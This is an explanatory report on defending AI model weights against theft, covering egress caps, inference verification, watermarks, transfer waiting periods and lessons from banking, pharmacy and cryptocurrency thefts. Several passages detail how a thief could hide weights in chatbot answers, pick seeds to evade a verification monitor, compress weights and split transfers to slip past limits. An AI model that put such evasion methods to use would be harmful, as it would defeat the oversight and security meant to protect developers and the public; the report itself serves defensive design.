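A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch because they can imitate honest rounding errors. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every leak of 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none, even at 0.030 bits. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. When run honestly, both models of this type varied three to four times as much as the others, which made leaks harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that rounding errors change which parts a token passes through, but say that four models are too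 few to tell.

At 0.030 bits per token, a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would leak about 1.9 gigabytes a day, so stealing a 1-terabyte model would take about 530 days. A longer test might also have caught some of these leaks, since a large service produces 250 answers very quickly. But a small secret could still leak quickly, since a 32-byte encryption key would fit into about 30 answers.

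### What the defender has to trust

Inference verification moves the problem to a smaller set of machines, which the thief must not control:

- **The verification server.** It needs a copy of the weights, so it is also a target. But it only has to send out verdicts, which allows a far lower cap than an inference server needs. It can also run on isolated hardware with simple, slow code.
- **The log.** If some answers leave without a record, or the record differs from what left, the check proves nothing.
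- **The choice of answers to check.** A thief who could predict it would hide data only in the others.
- **The seeds.** A thief who can pick the seed can send messages through that choice, and every token will look honest.

Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about whether outsiders can choose seeds. They allow it in their description of the attacker but rule it out in their list of assumptions. They are clearer in their practical advice, where they tell developers not to let customers set seeds at all.

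They also assume that the thief has no other way to send data, such as the timing of messages, and they tested only the standard way of generating text. Many services speed up generation by using a small model to draft tokens for the large one to approve. Some versions of this would make more tokens acceptable and so let more data leak.

### What verification costs

Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the difference at a factor of three to five, so checking every answer would add 20 to 33 percent to the computing needed to write them.

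Checking a random sample takes far less work than checking every answer. If a thief alters 1 percent of answers, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one altered answer. One may not stand out from the variation among honest answers, but a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. At 2 kilobytes per answer, a terabyte a day is 500 million answers, so the larger sample is 0.0025 percent of a day's traffic.

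The server checks the sample only after it has sent the answers. A thief who ignores the risk of detection can therefore still use the whole cap and finish in a day, unless someone reads the results and cuts the connection within hours. Rinberg and colleagues also describe a stricter version that holds each answer until it passes the check and writes a new one if it fails. That would limit the leak itself, but customers would have to wait for the check.

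Even developers who think theft is unlikely have a reason to install such a system, because it also detects faults in the service. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that made its models worse for weeks before anyone found it. Their method needed only 300 tokens to detect that a server was running a cheaper 4-bit version of a model.

### Putting the two kinds of erosion together

A thief can both shrink the weights and hide them. The table shows the combined effect for a 1-terabyte model and a terabyte of text a day, assuming the thief stays within what the verifier accepts and can collect all the answers.

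| What the thief can do | Weights originally at 4 bits | Weights originally at 16 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide the full weights | 200 days | 200 days |
| Also compress them to 1.15 bits | 58 days | 14 days |
| Also choose the prompts | 17–34 days | 4–8 days |

The bottom row is very pessimistic, since a thief can choose prompts only for the accounts they control, which are unlikely to produce all of the traffic. The middle row is more worrying. At the daily chance of detection implied by Mandiant's espionage cases, a spy would have about a 72 percent chance of remaining unnoticed for 58 days. Verification has to raise the daily chance of detection as well as lengthen the theft, and the developer needs a working alarm rule to raise that chance.

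### Changing the weights over time

Brown and colleagues also tested a defence similar to Greenblatt's shuffled neurons, in which the server regularly rotates parts of the network without changing its answers.

The researchers concluded that a thief who expects this defence can reverse it. In an experiment, they recovered a useful layer of a small model with a few dozen steps of extra training. Recovering the whole model at once seemed much harder, so the defence may still add some work for the thief.

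Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, report a better result in a different setting, where a model is split among many participants and none of them ever holds all of it. Transforming the weights every 30 seconds made responses 3 percent slower and used 10 percent more graphics memory. Long and colleagues found that someone who collected mismatched pieces and trained them to work together would need at least 60 percent of the text needed to train the model from scratch.

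An AI developer's own data centre usually lacks this protection. An intruder who can read every part of the model at one moment can save a complete copy of that version and send it out slowly. Later changes to the weights do not affect the saved copy. To gain the protection, the developer would have to divide the model among machines so that breaking into one does not give access to the others.

### Forensic watermarks

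Brown and colleagues consider watermarks the most attractive of the three defences they tested, although watermarks don't slow a theft. The developer makes tiny changes to a copy's weights to encode a 128-bit message, such as the time and the data centre where that copy was running. If the model later turns up elsewhere, the developer can read the message, find out where the leak happened and take legal action.

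Computing the mark for one layer takes only a tenth of a second. Brown and colleagues could still recover the message after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test the mark against deliberate attempts to remove it, nor do they report whether it survives heavy compression, which their results suggest a thief would use.

Reading the mark also requires access to the suspect weights, so defenders could check a stolen model that a criminal group published, but not one that a government ran in secret.

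## How would waiting periods work for authorised transfers of weights?

Developers copy whole models for ordinary reasons, such as opening a data centre, keeping a backup or supplying a cloud company that runs the model for customers. An egress cap makes these transfers too slow. At 90 gigabytes a day, the site in the earlier example would need 17 days to send out one copy of Kimi K3. The developer therefore has to provide a faster route for approved transfers, either over a separate connection or on disks. A thief who can get a transfer approved can use that route to avoid the cap, and does not need to hide the weights in a chatbot's answers.

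The thief may be a dishonest employee or an outsider with an employee's credentials. RAND explains that a spy who recruits an employee can lie about who they work for and what they want. An employee who thinks the company is too secretive may believe they are helping a campaign for transparency. A recruiter can also persuade someone to copy one file that seems unimportant, then threaten to report them unless they continue. Outsiders sometimes don't need an employee's help. In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook, the attackers got hold of a cryptographic key and used it to forge logins to accounts at dozens of organisations.

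### From request to transfer

A full procedure for a delayed transfer could have seven steps:

1. An employee requests the transfer, giving the model, its version, the destination and the reason.
2. A second person approves the request.
3. The system notifies people outside the requester's team.
4. The waiting period begins, and no weights move.
5. Anyone on the list of reviewers can cancel the transfer.
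6. If nobody cancels, the system makes the copy, and only to the destination in the request.
7. A log records every step, on a machine that neither the requester nor the approver can edit.

Any change to the details of a request should restart the waiting period. Otherwise, a thief could get approval for a genuine site and then switch the destination. The period should start only when the notices arrive, because a thief who controls the mail system could delay them.

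A transfer should need several people to approve it but only one to cancel it, because a mistaken approval may lose the weights for good, while a mistaken cancellation only delays the transfer by a few days. A disgruntled reviewer could abuse the power to cancel to block legitimate work, so a senior manager should look into repeated cancellations.

The storage system must also refuse any export that has not gone through these steps. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing approvals with split cryptographic keys, where each party holds one piece of a key and no piece is useful alone. A developer could give one piece to a simple machine that releases it only when the waiting period ends. This protects the encrypted copy in storage, but inference servers hold the weights in readable form, so they still need an egress cap.

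### Why somebody has to know about the request

A waiting period achieves very little unless people are notified of the pending transfer. At the daily chance of detection implied by Mandiant's espionage cases, ordinary monitoring would catch an intruder during a 48-hour wait without notice only about 1 percent of the time, and at the rate for all of Mandiant's cases, 9 percent. In Sandia's model of guards and fences, such a wait is a fence with no sensor. A notice acts as the sensor, and the wait gives people time to respond to it.

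The people who receive the notice need a way to judge the request. If the thief is using stolen credentials, a reviewer can telephone the supposed requester and ask whether they made it. The number should come from the company's own records rather than the request. A dishonest employee will say yes, so the reviewer also has to check the reason against something the employee does not control. For a copy to a new data centre, the reviewer could ask the site's manager whether they are expecting it.

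Adding reviewers helps only if they check the notices they receive. Suppose five people receive a notice and each has a 30 percent chance of spotting a theft. If they work independently, at least one of them will spot it 83 percent of the time. If so many notices arrive that each person's chance drops to 5 percent, the combined chance falls to 23 percent. The reviewers also may not work independently, since each may assume that someone else has checked.

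A developer can reduce this problem by naming one reviewer and keeping the transfer on hold until that person confirms it. The reviewer may still get into the habit of approving requests. If a company makes 200 of these transfers a year and faces one attempted theft in ten years, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 1,999 times out of 2,000. RAND's measures for SL4 include occasional tests of employees' integrity and staged attempts to steal the weights. A company could similarly add a fake request to the queue each month. If reviewers stopped only three of the twelve in a year, the company would know that its waiting period provided little protection.

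RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Limiting access to fewer people would make a waiting period work better, because there would be fewer accounts to steal and probably fewer requests to check.

### A 48-hour hold on a copy to a new site

Suppose a developer requires a 48-hour waiting period before model weights can be copied to a new data centre. If weekend hours count, a thief can request a copy at 6 p.m. on Friday and receive the weights at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 15 hours before the office reopens. This is a realistic worry, since Sophos found that most data thefts take place outside business hours.

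The developer can pause the waiting period from midnight on Friday to midnight on Sunday. The table compares a genuine request with one from a thief who has taken over an engineer's account and obtained a careless approval.

| Time | Genuine request | Thief's request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday, 4 p.m. | The notices go out and the clock starts | The same |
| Friday, midnight | The clock stops with 40 hours left | The same |
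| Sunday, midnight | The clock restarts | The same |
| Monday, 10 a.m. | The new site's manager confirms that a copy is due | The manager says that no copy is due, and a reviewer cancels |
| Tuesday, 4 p.m. | The copy begins | No weights have moved |

The genuine transfer waits four days in all, and copying the weights over a 10-gigabit connection then takes about 21 minutes. When the weights are going to a data centre that took months to build, the engineers can request the transfer a week early and lose no time. The wait is harder to accommodate when engineers can't plan a transfer in advance.

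Pausing the waiting period over the weekend is cheaper and probably safer than letting it run and keeping reviewers on duty. RAND already expects qualified security staff to be available at all times from SL2 upwards, but a security officer on a Sunday shift may not know whether the new site needs a copy, and may be unable to reach anyone who does.

### Stopping a thief from splitting the transfer

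Employees also move many smaller files, and a two-day wait for each would be hard to justify. But if the developer exempts transfers of up to 50 gigabytes, a thief could split Kimi K3 into 32 pieces and send them all in one afternoon without triggering a hold.

A withdrawal limit closes this gap. If exempt transfers can total no more than 50 gigabytes a week, the thief needs 32 weeks. Any transfer that would exceed the limit goes through the full waiting period, whatever its size. The limit has to cover the whole company, since a thief may control several accounts. It should also apply to transfers over the previous seven days, not the calendar week. Otherwise the thief could take 50 gigabytes just before midnight on Sunday and another 50 just after.

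Compression weakens this limit, as it does an egress cap. At 1.15 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 400 gigabytes and stealing it would take eight weeks, or four weeks at half a bit per parameter. A developer could add a yearly limit for each model, using the 5 percent that RAND suggests for SL4. That would allow 78 gigabytes of exempt transfers a year, so stealing even the half-bit version would take more than two years.

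### Emergencies

If a fire closes a data centre and the developer needs its model running elsewhere within hours, a 48-hour hold would prolong the outage. Most companies would therefore want a way to bypass the hold in an emergency. A thief will want to use the same bypass, and may be able to fake an emergency or cause one.

The developer can best prepare for an emergency, such as a fire, by sending encrypted copies of the weights to its backup sites in advance, under the normal waiting period, and keeping the keys elsewhere. After the fire, it has to release only a key, which is a few bytes long.

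If the company still needs an emergency transfer, it can drop the wait but restrict the destination. The weights could go only to sites on an existing list, with approval from, for example, four people in different departments who have spoken to one another. Adding a site to the list would always take the full 48 hours. A thief who triggered an emergency transfer could then only move the weights between the company's own buildings. The reviewers would still receive their notices and could stop the copy while it was running.

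Changing the waiting period, the list of reviewers or the list of sites should take at least as long as the waiting period itself. Suppose transfers are held for 48 hours, but changes to the software that runs the hold need only the 24 hours in RAND's rule for code changes. A thief could then propose a change that sets the hold to zero, wait a day, and copy the weights immediately.

Some organisations may decide to have no emergency path. At SL5, RAND puts security well ahead of keeping the service running, and would not let staff connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. NIST, however, advises organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation, its name for two-party control, where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. An AI company whose chatbot is down for two days loses money and customers, but a hospital or power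 company that relied on the model could have a stronger case for an override.

### What current rules require

RAND's 24-hour rule is a true waiting period, because a code change cannot take effect until the time has passed. It appears to be what RAND means by "time-buffered review" in its list of measures for SL4. But the rule does not cover copying weights, for which the published rules mostly add approvals instead.

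Under Anthropic's two-party control, which requires a security key and a second approver, access begins on approval and later expires. This limits how long a thief can use a permission but, unlike a waiting period, does not delay the first use. Anthropic presents the second approval mainly as protection against the takeover of a single account. As of May 2025, its security standard did not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", a group that includes any employee who can request temporary access to systems that process the weights. A waiting period would matter most for these employees. Anthropic also said that it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

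The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has stricter rules about who approves sensitive operations on the weights. Two people must approve, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest of five internal clearances. NIST's text suggests rotating these duties, which makes it harder for two dishonest employees to approve each other's requests. Neither the draft's two-person rule nor NIST's text includes a fixed wait.

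Thiergart and colleagues also require anything too big for the weight enclave's outgoing connection to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a disk. To collect it, someone has to enter the secure area, where at least two people with the top clearance must be present at all times, and leave through a pair of interlocking doors. This takes time and creates witnesses, but a courier who delivers Kimi K3 in a day still moves it about 17 times faster than a cap of 90 gigabytes a day would allow. The protection comes from the people involved and from the encryption, which makes a lost disk useless to anyone without the key. A developer could easily add a waiting period by locking the disk in a safe for two days and telling the reviewers that it is there.

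RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, which a developer could put in place within six to 12 months. RAND adapted them from the same NIST catalogue as the SL5 draft, and the report's summary mentions no waiting period. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 included approval by several people for sensitive access to the weights. A broader RAND guide to AI security lists 19 controls for model weights, including encryption and a rule that only authorised users may transfer the weights. None of the 19 imposes a delay or requires a second approval, so an authorised user with bad intentions could satisfy them all.

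### Releasing the key only to approved hardware

Once the waiting period ends and copying begins, the safety of the weights depends on the security of the new site. RAND warns that a less secure copy can undo the protection of all the others. One response is to encrypt the weights before sending them and release the key only after verifying the identity of the receiving hardware.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing environments. The developer first signs a list of conditions that the receiving machine must meet. When that machine wants to run the model, it asks a server called a key broker for a challenge, which is a single-use number. The machine's chips sign a statement containing the challenge and a fingerprint of the running software. The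 broker checks the signatures, confirms that the statement is fresh and compares it with the developer's conditions. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the key to the weights so that only that running program can open it. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

A related method has already protected a commercial model. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the research institute AVERI reported in August that it had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without either side seeing the other's secrets. Both parties could approve the code before the encrypted weights and test questions entered a secure enclave. The enclave belonged to Google, so the pilot did not test sending weights to a site outside the developer's control.

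These schemes restrict where the weights can run but do not impose a wait. If the hardware qualifies, the broker can release the key straight away. A dishonest employee who could add a machine to the approved list would get the key just as quickly.

The broker would be a good place to add a waiting period. The encrypted file could be sent during this period, with only the key held back until the end. For a genuine transfer over a slow connection, the wait might then add no time. If a reviewer cancelled the transfer, a thief would have only a file they could not read. But they could keep it and try to steal the key later, so holding back the file as well is safer.

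The hardware also has weaknesses. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing, the technology behind these schemes, was an important next step, but it was not yet ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues write that commercial products still do not claim to resist physical attacks. OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration uses made-up evidence on an ordinary computer, so its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but not the security of any chip.

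Pogorelec also notes that the broker cannot tell when an attacker is using a signing key extracted from a chip, because the signatures are valid. A waiting period would help if the attacker claimed to be a new site, since reviewers could ask why nobody had heard of it, but not if the attacker imitated a machine that was already approved. Servers may need the key again whenever they restart, so making each one wait two days would be impractical.

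## What do delays and withdrawal limits achieve in banking, pharmacies and cryptocurrency?

The published rules for model weights hardly use waiting periods, so most of the evidence on whether delays work must come from other fields. Pharmacies lock drugs in safes that take minutes to open, banks hold suspicious payments, and cryptocurrency companies limit how much money can leave at once. How well these measures work depends heavily on whether somebody notices the theft before the delay runs out.

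### Time-delay safes in pharmacies

A time-delay safe stays locked for a set time after a pharmacist enters the correct combination. *Preventing pharmacy diversion with time delay safes*, a page from the large US pharmacy company CVS Health, explains that robbers want to get in and out quickly. Staff cannot override the timer, so threatening them does not open the safe any sooner, and signs in the shop announce this. Ontario's rules ban override codes and keys, according to Blue Line's *Time-delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented in all community pharmacies*.

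British Columbia made the safes compulsory in September 2015, with a delay of at least five minutes. Alberta followed in July 2022, and Ontario announced its own rule in March 2023. The table combines Blue Line's figures for British Columbia with counts from the Alberta College of Pharmacy, which regulates that province's pharmacies, and from Now Toronto's *Ontario pharmacies are using time-delayed safes to lock up drugs*. The last row is a figure CVS gave to CBS News.

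| Place | Robberies before | Robberies after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British Columbia | 36 in 2013/14 | 2 in 2016/17 |
| Calgary, Alberta | 89 in 2021 and 58 in 2022 | 3 by 26 September 2023 |
| Toronto, Ontario | 60 by the same point a year earlier | 10 so far that year |
| 158 CVS stores around Indianapolis | Not given | 70 percent fewer within a year |

None of these figures comes from a comparison with similar pharmacies that had no safes. This matters in British Columbia, where robberies in Vancouver had begun to fall in 2014, a year before the rule, and 2013 had been unusually bad, so almost any later year would have looked better. The rule also required cameras, motion sensors and warning signs, and existing pharmacies had three years to comply. Statistical models of monthly police counts, which allow for trends and seasons, estimate the drop in Vancouver at 83 to 94 percent but show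 no clear effect on Vancouver Island, where robberies were rare. The models can't separate the effect of the safes from that of the other measures.

Calgary's figures are harder to attribute to other causes. At the 2021 rate, the city would have had about 66 pharmacy robberies by late September 2023, but it had three. Robberies fell similarly after the safes were introduced in several places and in different years, so the safes probably caused much of the decline. Some robbers may have moved on to other targets, which counts of pharmacy robberies would not show.

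CVS's numbers are less clear. Besides the 70 percent figure, the company told CBS News of a 50 percent decline since it installed the safes, and did not explain how the two figures relate. It also did not directly answer a question about whether robbers might turn violent while they waited.

A five-minute delay is enough in a pharmacy because the staff know about the robbery from the start, and the robber has to wait in a shop that the police may be driving towards. A thief copying model weights may be on another continent and may not have been detected, so a five-minute delay would not deter them, and even five days might not.

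### Holding suspicious payments

British banks normally have to make a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 more hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, as DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024) explains. The rule targets authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves.

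A bank may delay a payment only if it establishes its suspicion before the normal deadline, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). It must also need the time to question the customer or someone else involved, and may hold the payment no longer than necessary. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, notes that banks don't have to use this power.

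Here, banks delay a payment only if they already suspect fraud. This limits disruption because ordinary payments go through as usual, but fraudulent payments that look ordinary also go through. A thief with a stolen login would try to make a request for model weights look ordinary. Developers copy whole models far less often than banks make payments, so it is practical for them to delay every request to copy one.

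Questioning the customer can also fail, because a victim of this kind of fraud believes the payment is genuine and may insist on it. The bank then needs other evidence. An AI company has the same need, because it cannot rely on a dishonest employee to confirm that a transfer is legitimate.

The official documents date from 2024, when the rule was new, so they explain its purpose but provide no evidence of its effect. That effect will be hard to measure because banks hold the payments that look most suspicious, so fraud will be more common among held payments than among the rest even if the holds work well. A fairer test would compare the change in fraud losses after October 2024 at banks that use the power often with the change at banks that rarely use it.

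### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where it had an account. They requested $951 million and stole $81 million. The US Department of Justice later charged a programmer backed by the North Korean government, so this is the kind of attacker that worries AI developers most.

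Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters, found that luck had prevented a much larger loss. The New York Fed first rejected all 35 orders because they lacked the names of the banks that would pass the money on. The hackers corrected and resubmitted them, and five orders, worth $101 million, went through automatically. According to Bentley (2016), in *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*, the Fed told Reuters that it had blocked the other 30 for a sanctions review and only later judged them potentially fraudulent.

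The word "Jupiter" in the address of a bank in the Philippines triggered the review, because it was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions. Four of the five orders that the Fed had already paid contained the same word. The fifth, for $20 million, later failed. Fortune (2016) reported that the hackers had written "fandation" instead of "foundation", which led Deutsche Bank to ask Bangladesh Bank about it.

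The Fed had doubts on the first day, but nobody received its questions. The hackers had attacked on a Thursday evening in Dhaka, just before the Bangladeshi weekend, and sabotaged the system that printed incoming messages.

| Time in New York | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday, from 9:55 a.m. | The orders arrive. Later that day the Fed pays five of them |
| Thursday, about 5 p.m. | The Fed questions 12 of the orders, but it is 4 a.m. in Dhaka |
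| Friday | The Fed reviews the orders by hand and sends two more messages, which don't get through |
| Saturday, about 1:30 a.m. | Staff in Dhaka get the printer working and discover the theft. They email a Fed address that nobody reads at weekends |
| Monday, about 1 a.m. | Bangladesh Bank gets a message through the payment system |
| Monday, 7:30 a.m. | The Fed's staff arrive for work |
| Monday evening | The Fed confirms that it has alerted the banks that handled the money |

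We can use this timeline to estimate what a fixed hold would have achieved if the Fed had placed one on the five payments on Thursday afternoon. A 24-hour hold would have ended on Friday, before anyone in Dhaka knew about the payments. A 48-hour hold would have ended on Saturday afternoon, when Bangladesh Bank knew but couldn't reach the Fed. A 72-hour hold would have ended on Sunday, before the Fed's staff could read the warning. A hold of two New York working days would have lasted until Monday afternoon, a few hours after they could read it.

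The two banks had no 24-hour hotline, so their weekends and the time difference used up nearly four days. The 48-hour hold would have been long enough if they had been able to reach each other by phone. The Fed later set up a 24-hour hotline for its account holders, according to Das and Spicer.

The Fed also lacked a way to spot odd payments as they happened, and usually looked for unusual patterns the day after. Bangladesh Bank had sent it 285 orders in the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day, and none had gone to an individual. Then 35 arrived in one morning, mostly for individuals. A simple rule could have held them for a person to check.

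Reuters' *NY Fed and Bangladesh’s Central Bank Are Scaling Back Cybersecurity Measures* (2016) reported that by August 2016 the two banks had agreed to withdraw extra payment checks they had introduced in response to the theft.

### Cryptocurrency vaults

Whoever holds the secret key to a bitcoin account can move the money at once, and no bank can reverse the payment. *Bitcoin Covenants* (Möser, Eyal and Sirer, 2016) proposes a vault that delays withdrawals so the owner has time to cancel them.

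The owner has two keys, a vault key for ordinary withdrawals and a recovery key kept offline. A withdrawal with the vault key appears on the public blockchain, the shared record of all transactions, but the coins stay locked until the network has added a set number of blocks, such as 100. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so 100 blocks take around 17 hours. If the owner didn't request the withdrawal, they can use the recovery key during the delay to send the coins back into a vault, where the delay starts again.

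Even a thief who steals both keys cannot take the money if the owner cancels each withdrawal the thief starts, and this can go on indefinitely. Möser and colleagues acknowledge that the thief could demand a share of the coins in return for giving up, but blackmail requires contact with the victim and gives the police a lead. Hacking Distributed's *How to Implement Secure Bitcoin Vaults* (2016) argues that thieves who expect to fail will be less likely to try.

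A vault's delay protects the coins only if somebody is watching the blockchain. An owner who doesn't look for 17 hours can lose them, although MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults* notes that a monitoring service, called a watchtower, can watch instead. A longer delay gives more time to react but makes the money harder to use. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (Swambo, Hommel and colleagues, 2020) leaves the length of the delay to the owner and recommends dividing the money among many vaults, so that one successful theft takes less.

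The proposal by Möser and colleagues required a change to Bitcoin's software, while Swambo and colleagues get a similar effect by signing transactions in advance and then deleting the key. Both papers contain designs and arguments about how a thief would behave but no data on thefts from vaults in use, so they are useful mainly as a precise model of a waiting period.

Dividing money between vaults doesn't apply as well to model weights, because the coins in each vault are useful on their own, whereas an inference service needs all the parts of a model to work together.

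### Limits on bridges between blockchains

A bridge lets people move value from one blockchain to another, typically by locking up coins on the first and issuing matching tokens on the second. A popular bridge therefore holds a lot of other people's money, and several bridges now limit how fast that money can be withdrawn.

Chainlink's *How Rate Limits Work* describes a bridge that limits transfers with a token bucket, the same method a developer could use for an egress cap. The bridge rejects any transfer larger than the remaining capacity. Wormhole (2024), another bridge operator, limits the value that can leave each blockchain in 24 hours and delays transfers that would exceed the limit.

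Some bridges add a challenge window, a period in which monitors can object to a withdrawal before it becomes final. Range's *IBC Rate Limits* gives the example of a one-hour hold on transfers above $1 million. A design document for Wormhole sets a 24-hour wait for every large transfer. A thief can avoid the wait by making many small transfers, so Wormhole counts these towards its daily limit.

Ronin, a bridge used by players of the online game Axie Infinity, had no such protection in March 2022. Hackers took over five of the nine keys that approved withdrawals. In only two transactions, they removed 173,600 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and $25.5 million in digital dollars, together worth more than half a billion dollars. The company that ran the bridge discovered the theft on 29 March, six days after it happened. The company admits in its own account, *Back to Building*,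 that it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean group.

A waiting period alone would probably not have helped. If the bridge had held both withdrawals for five days and they had still gone unnoticed for six, nobody would have cancelled them in time. They might have gone unnoticed for even longer, because no money would have been missing during the hold. After the theft, the company planned to require human approval for withdrawals of that size.

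Ronin had a withdrawal limit by August 2024, when someone found another flaw in its bridge. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports withdrawals of about 4,000 ether and $2 million, the most the bridge allowed in one transaction. The operators shut the bridge down about 40 minutes after the first suspicious activity. The amount withdrawn was about 1.4 percent of the more than $850 million in the bridge.

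A before-and-after comparison of the two Ronin cases could mislead, because the people who took the money in 2024 were white hats, hackers who look for flaws in order to report them, and they warned the company themselves. A hostile thief might have tried again immediately. If the limit applied only to single transactions, a withdrawal of the same size every minute for 40 minutes would have totalled about $470 million. A limit needs to cover the total over a period, and somebody still has to respond within that period.

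Two thefts in 2026 show that a quick response achieves little when money can leave at once. On 18 April, hackers tricked a bridge run by KelpDAO into releasing tokens worth about $290 million in a single transfer. BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) reports that KelpDAO shut down its systems within 46 minutes, which blocked an attempt to take another $95 million but was too late to stop the first transfer. On 30 May, thieves took about $305,000 from the bridge run by Alephium in 64 seconds, before anyone could step in.

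After the KelpDAO theft, several companies called for hourly limits. BeInCrypto's *BitGo, Polygon Among Industry Giants Pushing Rate Limits* quotes Guy Young, a contributor to the cryptocurrency project Ethena, who argued that Ethena's limit of $10 million an hour would have prevented the loss, though it would more likely have reduced it. If a full hour's allowance was available at the start and refilled continuously, the thieves could have taken up to $18 million in 46 minutes, about 6 percent of what they got. This estimate assumes the operators would have noticed a series of smaller thefts as quickly as one enormous transfer.

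The KelpDAO thieves had also spent weeks preparing. LayerZero, whose messaging system the bridge used, traced the break-in to 6 March, 43 days before the theft. The intruders altered LayerZero's servers to give false information to the program that approved transfers, but correct information to the monitoring tools. An hourly limit in the bridge would still have applied, because it wouldn't have depended on those servers. This is also a reason to put an egress cap in separate hardware.

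Shutting a system down quickly also affects people uninvolved in the theft. The KelpDAO thieves used their tokens as collateral for loans on Aave, a lending service, which then froze ether lending on five blockchains to prevent further losses. The affected markets held more than $6.7 billion in reserves, according to BlockSec. An AI company that cuts its outgoing connection would interrupt service for all its customers, so staff may hesitate to do it because of one uncertain alarm.

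### How money differs from copied weights

A late response would probably do less for an AI company than it did in these banking and cryptocurrency cases, because stolen money can sometimes be recovered. Bangladesh Bank got its $20 million payment reversed. Three days after the KelpDAO theft, the Arbitrum blockchain's emergency council moved about 30,766 stolen ether to an address the thieves could not use, according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). BlockSec valued this ether at $71 million and estimated that about 31 percent of the thieves' proceeds had been frozen or intercepted by 22 April. Alephium's bridge operators destroyed 96.4 percent of the unbacked tokens the thieves had created.

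None of these remedies works for a copied file. The police might seize a thief's computer, but the developer could never be sure that it held the only copy. An AI company that discovers a theft an hour later can therefore do little to undo it, while a bank still has some chance of recovering a fraudulent payment after the same delay.

Theft of money is also easier to notice, because eventually an account doesn't balance or a customer can't make a withdrawal. Even Ronin discovered its theft after six days. Copying weights leaves the original in place and the model keeps working as before, so an AI developer needs better monitoring than a bank to get the same benefit from a delay.

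Stopping a theft partway protects an AI developer better than it protects a cryptocurrency bridge. A thief who takes 1.4 percent of the money in a bridge can spend it, so a withdrawal limit reduces the loss only in proportion to the amount it keeps from the thief. If a thief copies Kimi K3 under a cap of 90 gigabytes a day and the developer cuts the connection after six hours, the thief has 22.5 gigabytes. That is also about 1.4 percent of the total, but the fragment is probably useless as a model.

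The advantage disappears as the thief collects more. Each extra hour of a money theft costs the owner about the same amount, whereas the early hours of a weight theft do little harm. At some point, though, the thief has enough for a working model and the damage is nearly complete. Nobody knows exactly where that point is, but RAND's warning suggests it could come as early as a quarter of the way through. Compression also makes it come sooner. If the thief had first shrunk Kimi K3 to 175 gigabytes, the same six hours would yield 13 percent of the compressed file.

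A thief who has stolen part of a model may also come back for the rest. A bank that stops a fraud after the first payment can treat the remaining money as safe once it has fixed the flaw. But an AI company has to keep a record of which pieces were stolen, because a second theft of the same model needs only the missing ones. A withdrawal limit that resets every month would not protect against this, so the company also needs a running total of how much has been withdrawn over the life of each model.

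Bridge operators can ease their limits by subtracting incoming transfers from outgoing ones, but AI developers cannot. Wormhole now does this for some digital dollars, having found that honest customers often used nearly all of the daily allowance, partly because they moved the same money back and forth. Money that comes back reduces the possible loss, but data sent into a data centre does not undo a copy that has left, so an egress cap has to count every outgoing byte.

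## Should access to large amounts of computing power be slowed too?

A thief who has copied a model's weights still needs computers to run them. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would fill 20 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the chips need some extra memory for conversations. Making the thief wait for those chips could give the developer more time. Compression weakens this protection too, because weights compressed to 400 gigabytes would fill only five chips, if the thief could run them in that form.

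Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that running costs can make stolen weights less valuable. Many models give better answers when they compute for longer. Ord imagines that training stays at the level of GPT-4 while the computing behind each answer grows 100-fold. A thief would avoid the cost of training, which falls about fourfold a year, but would still have to pay for the computing behind each answer. Running the model as widely as a leading company does would cost far more than training it.

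The argument is weaker for a thief who doesn't need many answers. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only some long conversations and doesn't have to serve millions of customers.

### Using the model where it is

Intruders may not need to get the weights out. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* points out that hackers could run the model on the owner's machines and send it requests from outside, which would give them most of the benefits of a stolen copy. An egress cap hardly affects this, because receiving a million tokens a day would use about 2 megabytes, or 0.002 percent of a budget of 90 gigabytes.

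When a model is used without monitoring inside the data centre, the owner knows where the computers are and can switch them off, unlike the victim of a completed theft. In the Redwood Research essay on upload limits, Greenblatt judged such use considerably less bad than losing the weights, but still able to cause huge problems.

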